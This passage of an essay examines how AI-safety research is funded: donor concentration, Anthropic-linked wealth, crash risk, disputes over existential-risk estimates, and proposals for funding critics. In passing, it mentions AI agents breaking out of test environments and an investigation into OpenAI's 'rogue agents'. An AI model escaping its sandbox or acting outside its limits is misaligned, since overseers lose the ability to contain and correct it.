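Anthropic's safety policy recommends outside reviewers and requires that they have no financial interest in the company. But Karnofsky, who led the work on that policy, has noted that Anthropic's employees could become major donors to the nonprofits best suited to do the reviews. A reviewer who owns no Anthropic shares could therefore still depend on donors whose wealth is mostly in those shares.

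Organisations differ on which money from the AI industry they accept. METR, which evaluates AI systems, told Transformer that it refuses money from AI companies, their executives and anyone it works with directly on major decisions about risk. The research group Epoch AI accepts money from AI companies. The Center for AI Safety, FAR.AI and MIRI had no published policy on gifts from the companies' employees when Transformer reported in March 2026. METR's rule is the safest, but it is easier to follow for an organisation that other donors are eager to fund.

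AI wealth also undermines the main advantage of having several donors, which is that they are unlikely to leave together. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Manifund's founder, Austin Chen (2026), asked how likely the leading AI companies were to lose around 80 percent of their value within two years. A commenter reported an AI model's estimate of 10 percent and would have guessed higher. Chen suspects that Tallinn's and Moskovitz's fortunes are also heavily exposed to AI. If a centre's donors all depend on AI shares, there could be a 10 percent chance that they cut back together within two years.

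TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* warns that a crash would shrink the budget for examining AI just as the need for that work grew. Another of Chen's commenters thought this might not matter, because money for AI safety would be worth much less after a crash. Who was right would probably depend on the cause of the crash. The field could manage with less if AI had simply stopped improving, but it would need the money badly if investors had pulled out after a serious accident.

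### An event nobody can count

Human extinction has never happened, and nobody would be left to record it, but researchers can count smaller failures, such as AI agents breaking out of a test environment. Berger told Smith that the world was now seeing what his colleagues had predicted years earlier. Successful predictions are a fair reason to trust them more about AI's near-term behaviour, but much weaker evidence about extinction, which would require many further steps.

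The value of preventing extinction is even harder to test. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, a working paper from Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, argues that leading estimates are much too high. He attributes this to three mistakes: confusing the risk over all future time with the risk in one period, ignoring the other dangers humanity will face later, and neglecting how populations change. He thinks correcting them might lower the value enough to threaten the ethical case for the work.

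A simplified example comparing risk this century with risk in later centuries shows why the second point matters so much. Suppose a project lowers the chance of extinction this century by one percentage point. If humanity survives this century and every later one carries a 10 percent risk, it can expect to last 1 ÷ 0.1 = 10 centuries, counting this one. The project is then worth 0.01 × 10 = 0.1 centuries. If the risk in later centuries is only 0.01 percent, the expected future is 10,000 centuries and the project is worth 100 centuries.

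The two answers differ by a factor of a thousand because of an assumption about the distant future. Economists who doubted Coale and Hoover could check their claims by comparing countries, but there are no data on the risk of extinction in the year 3000. Critics of existential-risk studies therefore have to argue mostly about assumptions, and if donors find those arguments unconvincing, there will seldom be evidence to show that the donors are wrong.

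### What the older fields lacked

Historians had to wait for archives to open before they could see how Carnegie and Ford had shaped political science. Much of the equivalent information about AI safety is already public. Manifund's *Trace* collects grants from public sources, and Epoch AI's *Funders* lists every donation of $70,000 or more. *Funders* includes five grants from Coefficient Giving between March 2025 and October 2026, totaling about $34.6 million.

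The grant records have large gaps. According to Manifund, Coefficient Giving's public database omits a grant of more than $70 million to Redwood Research, and Trace can itemise only 9 percent of the Tactical Opportunities Fund's estimated giving. Historians will also still need letters to learn who first proposed a project or why a funder rejected one, since lists of grants don't include this.

The main donor, Open Philanthropy, has also studied the precedents. Muehlhauser did his research on early field growth for the organisation, which later admitted that it held "a concentrated share" of AI-safety philanthropy and asked other funders to correct its blind spots. It may still fail to avoid the dangers it knows about, but it has had far more histories of foundation-built fields to learn from than Ford's officers had when they started funding area studies.

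### The case for keeping a field to its purpose

A donor may not want the field to become independent. If an engineered pandemic could kill most of humanity, someone who pays for research to prevent one can reasonably object when the researchers drift into other topics. Cari Tuna, one of Coefficient Giving's two main donors, told Stanford PACS, a university centre that studies philanthropy, that the freedom to act under uncertainty is one of philanthropy's most underused advantages. Berger thinks philanthropy should support causes that have a strong ethical case but that neither voters nor markets would pay for.

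Independence can also replace a donor's priorities with worse ones, such as the preference for prestigious journals that the Future of Humanity Institute encountered at Oxford. *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life* describes how existential-risk studies has already gone through successive "waves" of research with different definitions, values and methods. A donor who paid for one wave could find that researchers in the next had little interest in the original problem.

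This argument is convincing for organisations with a definite task. A group that screens DNA orders for dangerous sequences doesn't need to spend half its time asking whether screening is a good idea.

The argument for keeping researchers to a field's founding purpose is much less convincing for those who judge whether that purpose is the right one. Demography's patrons were also sure they had identified a grave danger, and many demographers agreed. The belief that population growth kept countries poor needed testing more than the programmes built on it did. The correction came only in 1986, after some governments had used coercion to lower birth rates. Keeping demographers to the founding purpose would have delayed the correction further.

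Even a confident donor has a selfish reason to fund critics. Suppose it spends $1 billion a year, is 80 percent sure of its central belief, and sets aside $20 million of that budget for people who are free to attack it. Suppose also that if the belief is wrong, they have a one in four chance of proving it. The chance of discovering a mistake is then 0.2 × 0.25, or 5 percent. Discovering it would keep the other $980 million from being wasted, so the expected saving is $49 million from a single year's budget. The critics would be worth their cost as long as their chance of exposing a mistaken belief was at least about one in ten.

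Those odds may be optimistic for a subject with so few facts to settle an argument. Critics would still help by exposing assumptions, like the one about later centuries, that a donor might not notice it had made.

### Proposals for protecting critics

When the original version of Cremer and Kemp's paper came out in 2021, Cremer called for breaking up large funding bodies, protecting whistle-blowers, funding critical work and giving more people a say in grants. Funding critical work is the easiest of these for a donor to do alone. It works best if someone else chooses the critics, since a donor will prefer the ones it finds reasonable.

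The former advocacy leader who complained about the lack of written criteria proposes that funders publish a scoring system and explain any exceptions. He had helped run grant competitions for homelessness services, where a programme could earn points for getting clients into apartments or enrolling them in health insurance. He acknowledges that AI policy research has no results that are as easy to count. But even rough criteria would help a critic whose application was rejected tell whether the funder had marked it down for its methods or its conclusion.

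*How Philanthropy Might Help Us Reach Better Futures* (Forethought, 2026), by Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor, discusses why rich donors should consider delegating much of their giving. The Ford Foundation did something like this with its area fellowships in 1972. The choice of people matters most, because a scholar looking for money will hardly notice the difference if donors hand the decisions to the same 30 to 60 grantmakers.

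### Signs to watch

Outsiders can follow some of these changes without access to anyone's private files.

| Sign | Position in late 2026 | Evidence of growing independence |
|---|---|---|
| Largest funder's share | About 72 percent of listed AI-safety money in 2025 | Below half for several years, with the rest from unrelated fortunes |
| Permanent posts | No reliable public count | More salaries on university budgets or endowments |
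| Later careers of critics | A few known cases | Critics win grants and jobs about as often as similar colleagues |
| Survival after an exit | Only a partial test, from FTX | Centres keep most of their researchers after losing their main donor |

The third needs the most care. A researcher could list everyone who published against the donors' main premises in a given year, match each with a colleague of similar experience who did not, and check five years later who still had funding. If 10 of 20 critics and 14 of 20 colleagues were still funded, the difference could easily be chance. With 100 people in each group, the same percentages would be hard to attribute to chance, but the field may not have 100 such critics. For now, the evidence will have to come from individual cases, including where people like Thorstad get their next grants.

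Another effective altruist has published predictions for testing whether money from Anthropic is capturing the field. If it is, he expects Anthropic money to supply more than 40 percent of the funding for AI-safety nonprofits within five years, and organisations that recommend binding limits on AI to grow more slowly than the rest. The second prediction is the better test, because donors could supply a large share of the funding without influencing anything.

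One smaller funder, the Long-Term Future Fund, is already leaving the field. It made 100 to 200 grants a year through 2024 but has only 20 recorded for 2025, according to Manifund, and in August 2026 it announced that it was closing. Many of its grants went to individuals, and its records are public, so in a few years anyone could check how many of those people still work on existential risk and who pays them.
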